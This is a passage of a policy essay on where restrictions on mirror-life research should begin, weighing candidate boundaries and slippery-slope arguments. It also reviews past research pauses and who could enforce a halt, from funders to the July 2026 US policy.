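Almost nobody in the debate defends making a mirror organism or wants to stop work on mirror molecules, so a restriction has to begin somewhere between the two. The 2024 group asked governments to stop research aimed at a mirror bacterium and to prevent the production of certain components, but it offered no general test for other research. Evans and colleagues worried that some scientists might conclude that all enabling research was acceptable until making a mirror bacterium had become almost trivial. Others might avoid anything that could eventually help somebody make one, which would be absurd, since "all biochemistry produces precursor knowledge".

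### What the Manchester and Washington meetings settled

Scientists went to Manchester in September 2025 hoping for a consensus on limits, according to Smithsonian Magazine. The clearest public statement of a conclusion comes from James Smith, whose fund sponsored the separate technical workshop in the city. He told the Washington workshop that his takeaway from the Manchester workshop was the importance of protecting the benefits of work on mirror drugs. That was one participant's impression, and hardly anyone wants to restrict work on mirror drugs.

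According to Nature's news story *How should 'mirror life' research be restricted?*, Ting Zhu, whose research some scientists regard as a possible threat, could not attend the Manchester conference. Any agreement reached there would have been less useful without Zhu, the best-known person it would restrict.

Less than two weeks later in Washington, people were still discussing where to draw the lines. The National Academies proceedings record individual opinions and no joint conclusion. Philip Dawson said that mirror molecules offered significant benefits and few risks. James Wagstaff thought that mapping the "slippery slope" from harmless research to mirror life might help people find clear lines that protected useful research. Nicholas Adams thought that natural barriers might stop anyone from getting as far as mirror life.

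Andrew Ellington suggested that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Ribosomes make a cell's proteins, and a mirror version would make mirror proteins. Adamala would like scientists to stop there, while Zhu wants to develop one. Ellington is among the strongest critics of the 2024 warning, so someone can think the danger is exaggerated and still see a sensible place to pause.

The workshop that David Gillum and others organised that October came closer to a conclusion. According to the University of Kent commentary, participants roughly agreed that work on mirror molecules should continue, that efforts to create mirror organisms should not, and that research between the two needs special oversight. But fewer than a third of those polled there wanted to prohibit research aimed at mirror organisms. Many people evidently think nobody should do this work but are unsure about forbidding it,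 perhaps because they see no hurry or distrust the people who would write the rule.

### Four possible boundaries

The proposals made in public fall into four groups.

| Boundary | Who favours it | What it protects | What it would wrongly stop | What it would let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the creation of a mirror organism | UNESCO's bioethics committee; Fady, as a first step | Nearly all of mirror biology | Almost nothing | All enabling research |
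| Creation and the closest enabling research | The 2024 group, for certain components; Oehm; a RAND scientist, who wants a wide margin | Most mirror drugs and materials | Some cheaper ways of making mirror drugs | Whatever the list of components leaves out |
| Case-by-case licensing of larger mirror systems | Many at the Gillum workshop; Evans and colleagues propose something similar | Useful work that reviewers approve | Good projects that cannot survive the delay | A series of approvals that each look harmless |
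| No special rule for mirror research | Zhu, who would regulate by danger and not by handedness | All present mirror research | Possibly some harmless work of ordinary handedness | Everything, until a general rule applies |

Evans and colleagues offer a useful test for comparing possible boundaries. A good boundary makes it clear which side a project falls on and marks a difference that matters morally. Their model is the line in human gene editing between changing a living patient's cells and making changes that descendants would inherit. By contrast, they consider a line between serious and non-serious diseases unclear, because people disagree about conditions such as deafness. For experiments that mix human and animal cells, a line based on animal intelligence would be arbitrary even if researchers could measure intelligence, because there would be no good reason to stop at rats and not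 at pigs.

A restriction could cover only the creation of a mirror organism. This boundary works well because reproduction is the source of the danger and is fairly easy to recognise, but it still needs a careful definition. The Government Office for Science reports that participants at the UK roundtable grouped organisms with "any biological unit capable of self-replication". That wording would also cover something that multiplied but was arguably too simple to count as an organism.

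Paul-Enguerrand Fady would begin with a global moratorium on research explicitly intended to bring the creation of mirror cells closer, according to BBC Science Focus. Conferences could then debate which other advances come too close to creating them. A rule based on intent is easy to agree to because nobody says they have that intent. But if two laboratories did the same experiment, the rule would cover only the one that was open about its aim. It would work best for funders, who can read a proposal's stated purpose.

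The main objection to restricting only the last step is that it leaves no margin for error. Sebastian Oehm says that the history of regulating science shows "you don't want to draw the line just before the final bad outcome", because even a small breach then puts the world at risk. This is a strong point because most rules can tolerate some violations, whereas a single mirror bacterium in the wrong place might be enough to cause a disaster.

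**Creation and the closest enabling research.** Evans and colleagues do not endorse any one boundary, but they say that making a mirror ribosome could be the prohibited step for now, since a scientist who made one would know it. That boundary is clear, but a mirror ribosome would be harmless by itself. The moral reason to prohibit making one is the worry about what other people might do afterwards.

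Prohibiting work on mirror ribosomes would also mean a real loss. Zhu told Nature that a mirror ribosome "could dramatically accelerate pharmaceutical discovery". Zhu has never wanted to make a mirror cell and expects even a working mirror ribosome to take many more years. A prohibition today would therefore not deprive current patients of any drug, but it would end a long research programme and perhaps delay drugs for future patients.

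Few people would draw the line even earlier, at research on ordinary biology, and the 2024 group did not ask for that. Evans and colleagues consider that option and point out that it would mean giving up better protein drugs and a fuller understanding of how cells make proteins.

The RAND scientist's reply in Issues in Science and Technology argues for the widest version of this boundary, a "firebreak" large enough to make mirror organisms essentially unattainable for people who ignore the rules. Such people cannot now do the extensive and expensive groundwork themselves, so the way to stop them is for legitimate laboratories not to do it. The reply accepts that this may sacrifice useful science.

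The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish which research a restriction should cover. "Essentially impossible" is a very demanding standard, and a great deal of ordinary biochemistry makes a mirror organism slightly easier to create. Anyone who wants a restriction therefore has to name the work it covers and show that leaving that work undone would hold back a hostile group for a long time.

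Participants in the Gillum workshop wanted adaptive oversight for a "yellow zone" of research that falls between making mirror molecules and making mirror organisms. Under case-by-case licensing, a committee would review each project, whereas the workshop's evidence gates, like Evans and colleagues' decision points, would prompt a review of the whole area. BBC Science Focus describes another proposal, to limit which kinds of mirror DNA companies may make and sell, with short pieces remaining legal and very long ones forbidden.

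Licensing is the most flexible option, and its mistakes can be corrected. But Alta Charo told the Washington workshop that requiring approval in advance slows innovation and favours large, experienced companies over newcomers. A university chemist with a three-year grant might reasonably choose another subject rather than seek approval.

Allowing too much is harder to notice than restricting too much. A committee that considers one project at a time compares it with the last one it approved, and the difference will nearly always be small. After twenty approvals, the field may have reached a point that the committee would have refused to allow at the start. Gates handle this better because reviewers have to consider how far the whole field has come.

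**No special rule.** Zhu would apply the same rules to either handedness and use as a checkpoint the first self-reproducing cell of ordinary handedness assembled from biological parts. On this view, a mirror version would be much harder to make, so governments would still have time to write rules, and they would write better ones because they would know more.

The proposal has a good deal to recommend it, because it puts the checkpoint in research that people do openly and restricts nothing before then. But it depends on somebody noticing when research reaches the checkpoint, and this may already be difficult. Peter Carr, who co-chaired a National Academies committee on synthetic cells, described a new one from Adamala's laboratory in a July 2026 interview (Frueh 2026, *The Risks and Benefits of Synthetic Cells*). He said the cell, which has ordinary handedness, can grow, copy its own DNA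 and divide, but that nobody had yet built a complete cell from the ground up.

Whether Zhu's checkpoint has been reached depends on how much a cell must do for itself to count as self-reproducing, so supporters of new rules could argue that it has and opponents that it hasn't. This makes it a weak boundary by Evans and colleagues' test. It would be stronger if Zhu or someone else said in advance who decides whether it has been reached and what they should look for.

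### Two versions of the slippery-slope argument

People who want to restrict enabling research often say that it lies on a slippery slope. This can mean two quite different things.

In the logical version of the slippery slope argument, no principled difference separates one step from the next. If a short mirror protein is acceptable, so is a slightly longer one, and so on. Anyone who accepts the first step must then accept the last, and since the last is unacceptable, nobody should take the first.

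This argument is invalid, because many small differences can add up to a large one. No single day turns a child into an adult, yet a society can sensibly set a voting age. The same reasoning could equally be used to conclude that a mirror bacterium must be harmless because a short mirror protein is. And the ability to multiply outside a laboratory is a difference in kind, since it creates a danger that things unable to multiply do not pose.

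The logical version contains a fair warning about weak boundaries. If the only reason a rule stops at one point is that it has to stop somewhere, people will keep asking to move it a little further. The line between serious and non-serious diseases has this problem.

The causal version is the claim that taking one step makes people more likely to take the next. Evans and colleagues use the metaphor in this sense, though they describe an extreme case in which reaching one point "essentially foretells" reaching the next. This claim can be true, but it has to be shown with evidence.

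Suppose, as an invented example, that research would have to pass through four stages to lead to a disaster. If each stage had a 90 per cent chance of leading to the next, the chance of disaster would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent. If each had a 50 per cent chance, it would be about 6 per cent. Both cases are slippery slopes in the sense that each step makes the next possible, but they call for different policies.

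An effective rule against the last step would leave little risk for earlier restrictions to remove. On the steeper slope, if the rule cut the chance of the last step from 90 per cent to 5 per cent, the overall chance would fall to about 4 per cent, so a further rule against an earlier step could reduce the risk by 4 percentage points at most. If many people broke the rule and the chance of the last step fell only to 50 per cent, the overall chance would be about 36 per cent, and an earlier restriction could achieve much more. The causal argument for restricting enabling research therefore depends largely on the claim that many people would break a ban on the last step.

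The case for restricting a step in mirror life research needs evidence on three points. The first is how much sooner or more cheaply someone could take the next step than they could without this one. The second is whether anyone would want to take the next step. The third is whether a rule on later steps would stop them.

There is only poor evidence that the people now doing enabling research want to go further. But the RAND scientist's argument does not depend on their wanting to, because someone else who has read their papers may take the last step. That is the most important way enabling research could lead to mirror life, and asking today's researchers about their intentions reveals little about it.

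Charo gave the Washington workshop an example of a slippery slope that was predicted but did not happen. In the 1990s, when doctors began to test embryos for genetic disease before implanting them, some people expected parents to use the tests widely to choose frivolous traits. The tests required in vitro fertilisation, which is "expensive and unpleasant", and few people went through it for such reasons. She advised looking for natural brakes of this kind before designing a ban. The enormous cost of creating mirror life is one. However, that cost could stop holding the work back, because each advance in enabling research may make a mirror organism cheaper, whereas fertility treatment stayed unpleasant whatever the tests could do.

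Gene editing gives mixed evidence on whether people respect limits on research. Evans and colleagues say that the barrier against heritable changes has held for fifty years, even after much more precise tools arrived. Charo reminded the workshop that the Chinese scientist He Jiankui had implanted edited embryos in women. Nearly everyone has respected the barrier, and He Jiankui's breach affected a few families, but a similar breach involving a mirror bacterium might affect everybody. A norm that works well for gene editing may therefore not be strong enough for mirror life.

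Wagstaff's map would help regulators decide where to draw the line, but a detailed version would be hard to publish because it would also help anyone who wanted to make mirror life. A public version could name the broad categories that people already debate, and a small group that included sceptics such as Ellington could judge privately how much each would matter. Other researchers would have to take that judgement partly on trust, which is a real drawback for a rule that ends people's projects.

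### Who would decide that mirror life is safe

Most calls for a halt include a condition for ending it. The 2024 group's condition concerns "extraordinary dangers", and the stricter one in the Asilomar anniversary statement concerns "severe risks". Adamala and Glass, writing in The Scientist, asked for evidence that mirror bacteria do not pose "unacceptable risks".

"Extraordinary" and "severe" describe how large a danger is, which biologists could try to assess. Whether a danger is "unacceptable" also depends on what people would gain and who would be exposed, and biologists have no special authority on those questions.

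None of these wordings specifies who must be convinced, whether every expert, most experts or someone else. Evans and colleagues suggest that a group representing the wider society should make formal recommendations, and that experts should help turn its values into rules. That division seems right for an exit clause. Scientists would report how likely each kind of harm is, and a more representative body would decide whether that likelihood is low enough.

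Human gene editing shows the problem with a vague condition for lifting a restriction. Charo recalled that the organisers of a 2015 summit advised a moratorium until there was a "societal consensus", which they never defined. In 2017, a National Academies report from a committee she co-chaired replaced this with conditions that could be checked: trials of heritable editing would need a serious disease to treat, no reasonable alternative, extensive earlier testing and strict oversight. Some scientists complained that this amounted to a prohibition, but researchers could tell from the report what they needed to work on.

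The premises of the case for danger provide a similar list for mirror organisms. Strong evidence that mirror bacteria could not survive outdoors or inside a living body would be enough. Otherwise, researchers would have to show both that natural predators would control the bacteria and that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would cope with them.

Because of the evidence dilemma, only indirect studies would be available. These might persuade a reasonable person that the danger was no longer extraordinary, but they could hardly show that no environment or species was at risk. So the Asilomar condition is probably impossible to meet for many years, while the 2024 group's condition is difficult but perhaps possible to meet.

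In practice, then, the halt on mirror organisms is close to a ban. Charo's objection to moratoria without criteria is a good reason to say so openly, but a weaker reason to loosen the standard, since little would be lost if a refusal were mistaken.

The same exit clause would not suit enabling research, because a mirror ribosome would satisfy it immediately. A restriction on a component needs exit conditions that fit the reason for it. It could end if the case against the organism no longer held, or if the restriction was clearly not delaying anyone.

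An expiry date would also help for restrictions on components. If a restriction lapsed after, say, five years unless its supporters made the case for it again, a mistaken rule would not survive merely because nobody could prove the research harmless. An expiry date would be a bad idea for a restriction on the organism itself, because the rule could lapse when a committee failed to meet and allow something that no later committee could undo.

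## What earlier pauses in science achieved

Biologists paused some genetic engineering in 1974 and some research on bird flu in 2012, and most have agreed not to clone people or start pregnancies with edited embryos. Supporters of a halt to mirror life research can point to these episodes as proof that scientists can stop. How well the episodes serve as precedents depends on who stopped, for how long and how much they gave up.

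### Moratoria, bans, funding pauses and pledges

*Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology* (Herzog and Parson, 2016) defines a moratorium as a temporary or provisional prohibition of a specified activity. Unlike a ban, a moratorium is meant to end, so anyone who declares one has to settle what would end it, as well as what it covers, who adopts it and whom it binds.

People who call for moratoria often leave their purpose or meaning unclear. Herzog and Parson found eighteen proposals for a moratorium on climate engineering, the deliberate alteration of the global climate. Most did not explain what a halt would achieve, and one used "moratorium" and "ban" interchangeably. Cook-Deegan remarked in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a US bioethics commission, that "moratorium" sometimes means "a ban I don't want to call a ban".

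A moratorium can also become a ban through neglect. In 1974 the US Congress halted most research on living fetuses until a national commission reported. The commission recommended letting most of it continue and proposed a standing board to review difficult cases. The board lost its budget in 1980 and no new board replaced it. Without a board to review proposals, the government could not fund research on in vitro fertilisation for more than a decade, although nobody had decided to ban that funding. A restriction on mirror components could likewise become a ban if only a committee could lift it and that committee had no funding.

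A funding pause binds only people who take the funder's money. Private clinics continued in vitro fertilisation during one such pause, and by 1988 Congress's technology advisers had concluded that the government had lost its most direct means of influencing the work. Voluntary pledges also leave out anyone who doesn't make them, and they depend on participants caring what others think. According to Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026), the scientists who met in 1975 took responsibility partly by talking about it in front of witnesses.

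The 2024 proposal on mirror organisms combines a halt by governments with one by funders.

### Recombinant DNA

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put genes from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, phoned to object, and Berg put the experiment off. Within two years other researchers had found an easy way to make recombinant DNA, which joins DNA from different species, and scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to consider the hazards.

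The Academy turned to Berg. In a letter published in July 1974, his small committee asked scientists worldwide to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that could copy itself. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to write guidelines, and proposed an international meeting early in 1975. The pause was therefore narrow, and its organisers had already planned how to end it.

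About 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes three and a half days of argument, after which the organisers wrote a statement overnight. The statement proposed that most work resume under precautions matched to the estimated danger, and that some experiments wait. Only four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had helped to launch the pause and now wanted to end it without such detailed restrictions.

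An NIH committee adopted the statement as interim rules within a day or so. Formal guidelines followed in July 1976, setting four levels of laboratory containment and requiring weakened bacteria for riskier work. The guidelines could be amended, and within a few years experience had shown that the dangers were minimal, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. NIH did not substantially loosen the rules until the end of 1978.

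Cook-Deegan knew of no violations of the voluntary pause, but of two violations of the guidelines that replaced it. Early in 1977, two researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, copied rat genes with a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH committee had approved but the director had not yet certified. One of them, Axel Ullrich, destroyed the bacteria and repeated the work with a certified alternative, which was less safe. The public did not learn of this until Science reported it that September.

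The other breach was deliberate. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He had to resign as department head and lost several grants. Cook-Deegan thought that breaking the rules protecting patients was much more serious than breaking the DNA guidelines.

The best evidence that the rules had real authority comes from the Harvard laboratory of Charles Thomas. He called the dangers "imaginary" and publicly complained about the guidelines, but when investigators interviewed the researchers there, none said that he had ever broken them.

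Scientists complied at first because they were worried, and later because they saw that a breach could turn the public against the whole field. NIH also funded most of the research and could withhold its money, although privately funded researchers followed the guidelines too. Congress considered several bills and passed none. Cook-Deegan doubted that scientists would have accepted heavier or less flexible rules. They were competing to copy valuable genes, and he compared the pause to race drivers holding position "for a few laps under the caution flag", which they accept more readily than a permanent limit on their engines.

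The biologists of 1975 faced a similar evidence dilemma. Fredrickson notes that they had stopped the experiments they needed for answers. They dealt with this by starting with the work that seemed least dangerous and relaxing the precautions as results came in. Researchers can do much the same with mirror molecules, but not with a mirror organism, because even a weakened one would be what people fear.

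### Did the scientists at Asilomar judge their own case?

Luis Campos, a historian who helped to organise the 2025 anniversary meeting, distinguishes three ways of remembering the 1975 Asilomar conference: as a model of responsible self-government, as a needless disruption of good research, and as a self-serving attempt by an elite to avoid regulation (Cernea Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*).

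The standard criticism of the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA is that it left out too many issues and people. According to *CRISPR Democracy*, in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the organisers confined the discussion to the risks that molecular biologists knew best, above all accidental escape from a laboratory. They excluded weapons and ethics, and did not consider deliberate release or patents. Participants came from a dozen countries besides the United States, including Japan and the Soviet Union, but none from the developing world. Science for the People, a watchdog group, sent an open letter, signed by molecular biologists among others, saying that the profession could not regulate itself wisely alone. The participants never formally discussed it. Senator Edward Kennedy complained afterwards that the scientists "were making public policy. And they were making it in private."

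The neglected questions came up again in public disputes. Modified crops led to boycotts, lawsuits and a trade dispute, and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, a panel of residents concluded that such risks should not be decided "in the inner circles of the scientific establishment", according to the University of Kent. Hurlbut (2025) concludes in *Taking responsibility* that self-regulation won scientists some freedom in the short run but eventually produced "reactive distrust". It is hard to know how much of the distrust of modified crops came from a meeting held two decades before farmers planted them widely.

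The reply is that the meeting could only have answered a narrow question. *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (Genetic Literacy Project, 2015) describes a reunion twenty-five years after the meeting, where the consensus was that it had succeeded only because its organisers kept to safety. Its rules took effect almost at once, and even laboratories that did not have to follow them did so. The rules also turned out to be stricter than necessary, which suggests that the scientists were not going easy on themselves. Fredrickson makes much of this case, though he is hardly neutral, since he was director of NIH when it issued the guidelines.

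The criticism of Asilomar and the reply to it seem right about different things. A small group of experts can quickly settle how to contain a bacterium, but it has no special standing to decide whether farmers should grow modified crops. Safety is nearly the whole question for the mirror organism itself, so a narrow discussion leaves out little. The criticism does apply to restrictions on enabling research, which also involve patients, companies and countries that had no part in the 2024 warning.

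The charge of self-interest fits the 2024 warning about mirror life less well, because Adamala, Glass and others were giving up their own work, whereas the biologists at Asilomar were deciding how to resume theirs.

### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

By 2011 two research groups had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. US biosecurity advisers asked the journals Nature and Science to leave out details that might help someone copy the work. The advisers withdrew the request in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and the journals published both.

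In January 2012, during the dispute, leading flu researchers announced a voluntary sixty-day pause on such experiments, which ended up lasting a year. The Scientist's *The End of Days for H5N1 Moratorium* reports that US officials then agreed on a policy for deciding which of these experiments to fund. Anthony Fauci, who headed the NIH institute that paid for much of the work, expected researchers without NIH money to resume first. No breach of the pause came to light, but only a few laboratories could do these experiments, and they wanted public support when they restarted.

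The US government imposed a pause of its own in October 2014, which Akst's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* traces to the ferret experiments. The pause stopped new federal funding for work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. The head of a funding agency could exempt urgent projects, and the government only encouraged other researchers to join, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. The Congressional Research Service calculated that the pause affected only a small portion of federal research.

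The US pause on gain-of-function research ended in December 2017, when the health department published a framework for reviewing proposals for such research. Some experts thought the framework left important questions unanswered, including how to report results responsibly (CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*).

People still disagree about whether anyone broke the funding pause. NIH officials decided that certain experiments with hybrid coronaviruses in Wuhan, China, fell outside it. Some of the viruses later made specially bred mice sicker, and critics say the officials were wrong. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes the committee's deliberations, though the group campaigns on the subject and sides with the critics. The rule was open to dispute because it depended on what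 officials could reasonably expect an experiment to do, and a rule against work that brings mirror life closer would be open to dispute for the same reason.

The three years did not settle the argument either. In May 2025 a presidential order again stopped federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The policy that now covers mirror organisms appeared about fourteen months later. Scientists who agree to a short pause on a mirror component should therefore expect it to last longer.

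### Editing the human germline

Germline editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm, so that any resulting child can pass the change on. Governments restricted it long before anyone could do it well. By the 1990s Germany had made it a crime, while the US committee that reviewed gene therapy said only that it "will not at present entertain" proposals for germline editing.

Cook-Deegan showed how much that difference in wording could matter. In 1995 researchers proposed a way to help women who carry faults in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that release energy and have a few genes of their own. Doctors would move the nucleus of a woman's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. A daughter would pass on the donor's mitochondria, so the procedure counted as a germline change, although hardly anyone had it in mind when they argued for restrictions. The US committee could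 have allowed it by changing a sentence, while a couple in Germany would have needed a new law.

The news site STAT reported in November 2026 that patients get round the US prohibition on this procedure by travelling to countries without rules, where clinics routinely offer it.

By March 2015 new tools had made gene editing much easier, and a group that included Berg and David Baltimore, another organiser of the 1975 meeting, proposed a worldwide moratorium on heritable changes. That December, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety questions were answered and there was "societal consensus", a term they did not define and Charo later criticised. They did not call for a halt to laboratory research. Their statement had moral weight, but they had no means of enforcing it.

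In November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. The reaction probably strengthened the norm, since no other laboratory has announced a similar birth. But it came after the children were born, which would be too late if the forbidden result were a bacterium that could spread.

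He Jiankui and Cline each hoped to be first with a treatment, and each went ahead alone while most colleagues held back. Cook-Deegan concluded from Cline's case that "scientific priority and fame are powerfully seductive." Before the 2024 warning, the first laboratory to make a mirror organism might have expected a prize. Today it would attract much more blame than praise, which is a real achievement of the warning.

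### Cloning people

In February 1997, the public learned that scientists in Scotland had cloned a sheep, Dolly, from an adult cell. President Bill Clinton barred federal money for cloning people and asked private researchers to hold off. The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Recommendations of the Commission* noted widespread resistance to cloning humans but also the scientific importance of the discovery. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, nearly everyone agreed that nobody should use the technique to produce a child, mainly because it was so experimental.

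Cook-Deegan, writing that year, could think of no compelling reason to clone a person, and thought the main purpose of a moratorium might be to stop "an egocentric billionaire". He pointed out that a halt to federal funding would be useless against such a person. It would also fail to stop privately funded work on mirror life, where a determined private backer is at least as plausible a danger as a grant applicant.

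The administration drafted a bill that would have prohibited cloning for five years, with an expert report due six months before the prohibition expired. A similar expiry clause would suit restrictions on mirror components. Congress passed neither this bill nor its later rivals. Some of the rival bills would have outlawed all human cloning, including the creation of embryos for research. Others would have outlawed only placing a cloned embryo in a womb, and opponents called those "clone-and-kill" laws, as The New Atlantis' *Cloning Policy in the United States* recounts. In 2002, all seventeen members of a presidential council wanted to ban cloning to produce children. They disagreed about cloning for medical research, which seven wanted to ban, seven wanted to permit with regulation, and three wanted to place under a moratorium.

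The United States failed to pass a law that almost everybody wanted, because its supporters could not agree about related research. This is the most useful warning for mirror life among the four cases. A bill that prohibited both mirror organisms and mirror ribosomes could lose the votes of people who would support a ban on the organisms alone. Supporters of wider restrictions would do better to put them in a separate bill, even if that makes them less likely to pass.

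No one has credibly reported a cloned baby. A company linked to a religious sect claimed one in 2002 but never produced evidence. Many countries have outlawed human reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal ban, which suggests that the law is not the only reason it hasn't happened. Cloning animals often fails or harms the offspring, and other ways of having children satisfy most of the reasons someone might want a cloned child.

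### Was restraint only easy?

The record looks good until one compares what each halt demanded with how long it lasted.

| Halt | How long it lasted | What researchers gave up | Known breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | About seven months | A lead in a fast and valuable field | None |
| H5N1 pause | One year | Experiments that few laboratories could do | None |
| US gain-of-function funding pause | Three years | Federal money for a small share of research | Disputed |
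| Germline editing | Since 2015 | A chance of fame and of treating some families | One scientist, in 2018 |
| Reproductive cloning | Since 1997 | Very little | None confirmed |

Scientists have paused valuable work for a few months, but no case shows them giving it up for a long time. The pauses that lasted decades required them to give up very little. The halt on germline editing comes closest to a long pause on valuable work, but someone broke it within three years.

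Seven months of perfect compliance is also weak evidence that a halt would hold for thirty years. Suppose, for illustration, that a halt has a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year. The chance of a breach would be only about 1 per cent over seven months, but about 45 per cent over thirty years. The biologists' halt of 1974 could have had this weakness without anyone noticing.

Mirror life differs from the earlier cases in ways that mostly make restraint easier. Recombinant DNA and edited embryos already existed when people asked for a halt, and Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method of joining DNA the same year as Berg's letter. No mirror organism exists, few groups have the skills to work towards one, and little money depends on the research.

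Few groups were involved in 1975 too. Michael Imperiale told Michigan Public (2025) that the "very tiny number" of people doing the work then made it possible to keep control. He added that the tools are now cheap and widespread, so it is hard to imagine such a meeting succeeding again. Mirror biology is still closer to the genetic engineering of 1975 than to that of today, but this could change well before anyone can make a mirror organism. An agreement reached now would include most of the people who matter, while one reached in twenty years might not.

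Restraint is harder with mirror life than in earlier cases because the consequences of failure would be worse. According to *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Kevin Esvelt, who helped to invent a technique for spreading engineered genes through wild populations, asked in 2016 whether anyone has the right to run an experiment in which one mistake "affects the whole world". A rule on mirror organisms that was broken only once in thirty years might be no better than having no rule.

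Most of the successful pauses came when scientists had little to lose or only a short time to wait, so the sceptics are largely right about the history. An easy pause can still be useful, however. The recombinant DNA pause was valuable because its organisers used the seven months to prepare rules that outlasted it, and the funder that could enforce those rules was already involved. The germline summit called for a consensus but made nobody responsible for reaching one. If researchers find a profitable use for a mirror organism, a pledge made before then will probably not restrain them for long, and the rules will be much harder to write.

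## Who could enforce a restriction: funders, governments and treaties

The rules on recombinant DNA lasted partly because NIH, which paid for most of the research, could withhold funding from anyone who broke them. No single body has that much power over mirror life. Foundations, governments and international organisations could each stop some of the people who might one day try to make it. Four qualities matter in choosing among them: reach, enforceability, legitimacy and ease of correction. Reach is whose work a rule covers, and enforceability depends on what happens to people who break it. A rule is legitimate if the people it binds and those it protects have reason to accept the authority behind it. Ease of correction is how quickly a mistaken rule can be changed, though a rule that is easy to correct is also easy for a later government to drop.

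| Option | Reach | Enforceability | Legitimacy | Ease of correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals by funders | Applicants to those funders | Strong before a grant, weaker afterwards | Clear for a funder's own money, thin as a rule for a whole field | Very easy |
| US policy of July 2026 | Federally funded researchers and, in part, their institutions | Strong | An elected government acting without a vote in Congress | Easy |
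| National law | Everyone in the country, including companies | Strong | High | Slow |
| Moratorium recommended by UNESCO's bioethics committee | Every country, in principle | None | Broad, but only advisory | Easy |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nearly every country, but only weapons | Weak | High | Very slow |
| Agreement among the countries able to make mirror life | Whoever joins | Depends on how open they are with each other | Open to objection from countries left out | Moderate |

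Every option has weaknesses, and which ones matter most depends on what is being restricted. For a halt to making mirror organisms, reaching everybody matters more than being easy to change, because little would be lost if the halt turned out to be a mistake. For mirror components, ease of correction matters more, because a mistaken restriction could harm patients.

### Refusals by funders

Funders can act quickly because they don't need anyone's permission to turn a project down. Renaissance Philanthropy, a US non-profit that directs donors' money towards science, published its refusal on 18 November 2025 under the title "Why We Won't Fund Research Towards the Creation of Mirror Organisms". The Sloan Foundation has also refused to fund such research. Its grant record, *Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund*, lists a 2024 grant to support scientists' discussions of the threat.

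These refusals vary in scope. Ireland reports that several US funders have ruled out funding research aimed at creating mirror life, while others want the synthetic biology they fund not to enable it. The broader wording could exclude a mirror ribosome made for drug production, and an applicant would have to ask the funder whether it does.

In October 2025, UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, added mirror biology to the topics in its guidance on research with "potential misuse risk". Applicants must consider misuse, but the guidance does not rule out any research. Because it names the whole field, a cautious university might apply it to harmless work on mirror drugs. This milder approach could therefore worry more chemists than a refusal to fund a narrow set of projects.

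Foundations alone could not stop a determined effort, because a project on the scale of the Human Genome Project would need far more money than most of them give. Public funders matter more. Besides the US National Science Foundation, the National Natural Science Foundation of China paid for work on a "mirror-image central dogma", meaning mirror versions of the molecules that copy genes and use them to make proteins. The European Commission funded a consortium called MirrorBio with similar goals. Ireland reports that researchers have scaled back or abandoned these projects, which suggests that the agencies would lose little by promising not to fund them again.

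A refusal to fund mirror life research is easiest to enforce before anyone receives the money, because a project can later change direction without the funder finding out. Organisations that sign the *Bio Funders Compact* (June 2024), a voluntary pledge published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, promise to review the biosecurity of proposals, check on researchers after funding them, and make a named person or team responsible for both. They also promise to share what they learn about assessing risk. The compact covers biology in general and came out six months before the warning about mirror life, but its checks after funding would help signatories enforce a refusal to fund such research.

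Funders cannot stop people who pay for their own research. A company, a very rich individual or a military laboratory could go ahead even if every other funder refused. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, in which one willing funder can undo the restraint of all the others.

### What the US policy prohibits

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) reaches much further than a foundation's refusal to fund. Its twelve pages mention mirror life in only one sentence, which appears in two footnotes: "This includes creation of mirror organisms."

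Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research. A project meets the definition if it involves a biological agent, could have serious consequences for society, and "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" one of seven outcomes. The first is making the agent more harmful, and footnotes to the definition put the creation of mirror organisms under this outcome. Others include making the agent easier to spread, helping it to resist treatment, and recreating an extinct agent.

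Because the rule uses the word "seeks", a laboratory that set out to make a mirror organism would be ineligible even if it had no realistic chance of succeeding for decades. But like any rule based on intent, the rule depends on people being open about their aims.

The policy applies to everyone who receives or applies for federal life science funding, and to their institutions. A university that takes this money must check all its life science research, including privately funded work, and report any dangerous gain-of-function research to its main federal funder every year. But the policy only encourages the university to stop such research when it is privately funded. It also only encourages companies that receive no federal money to follow similar procedures, though failing to do so may affect their chances of getting federal money later.

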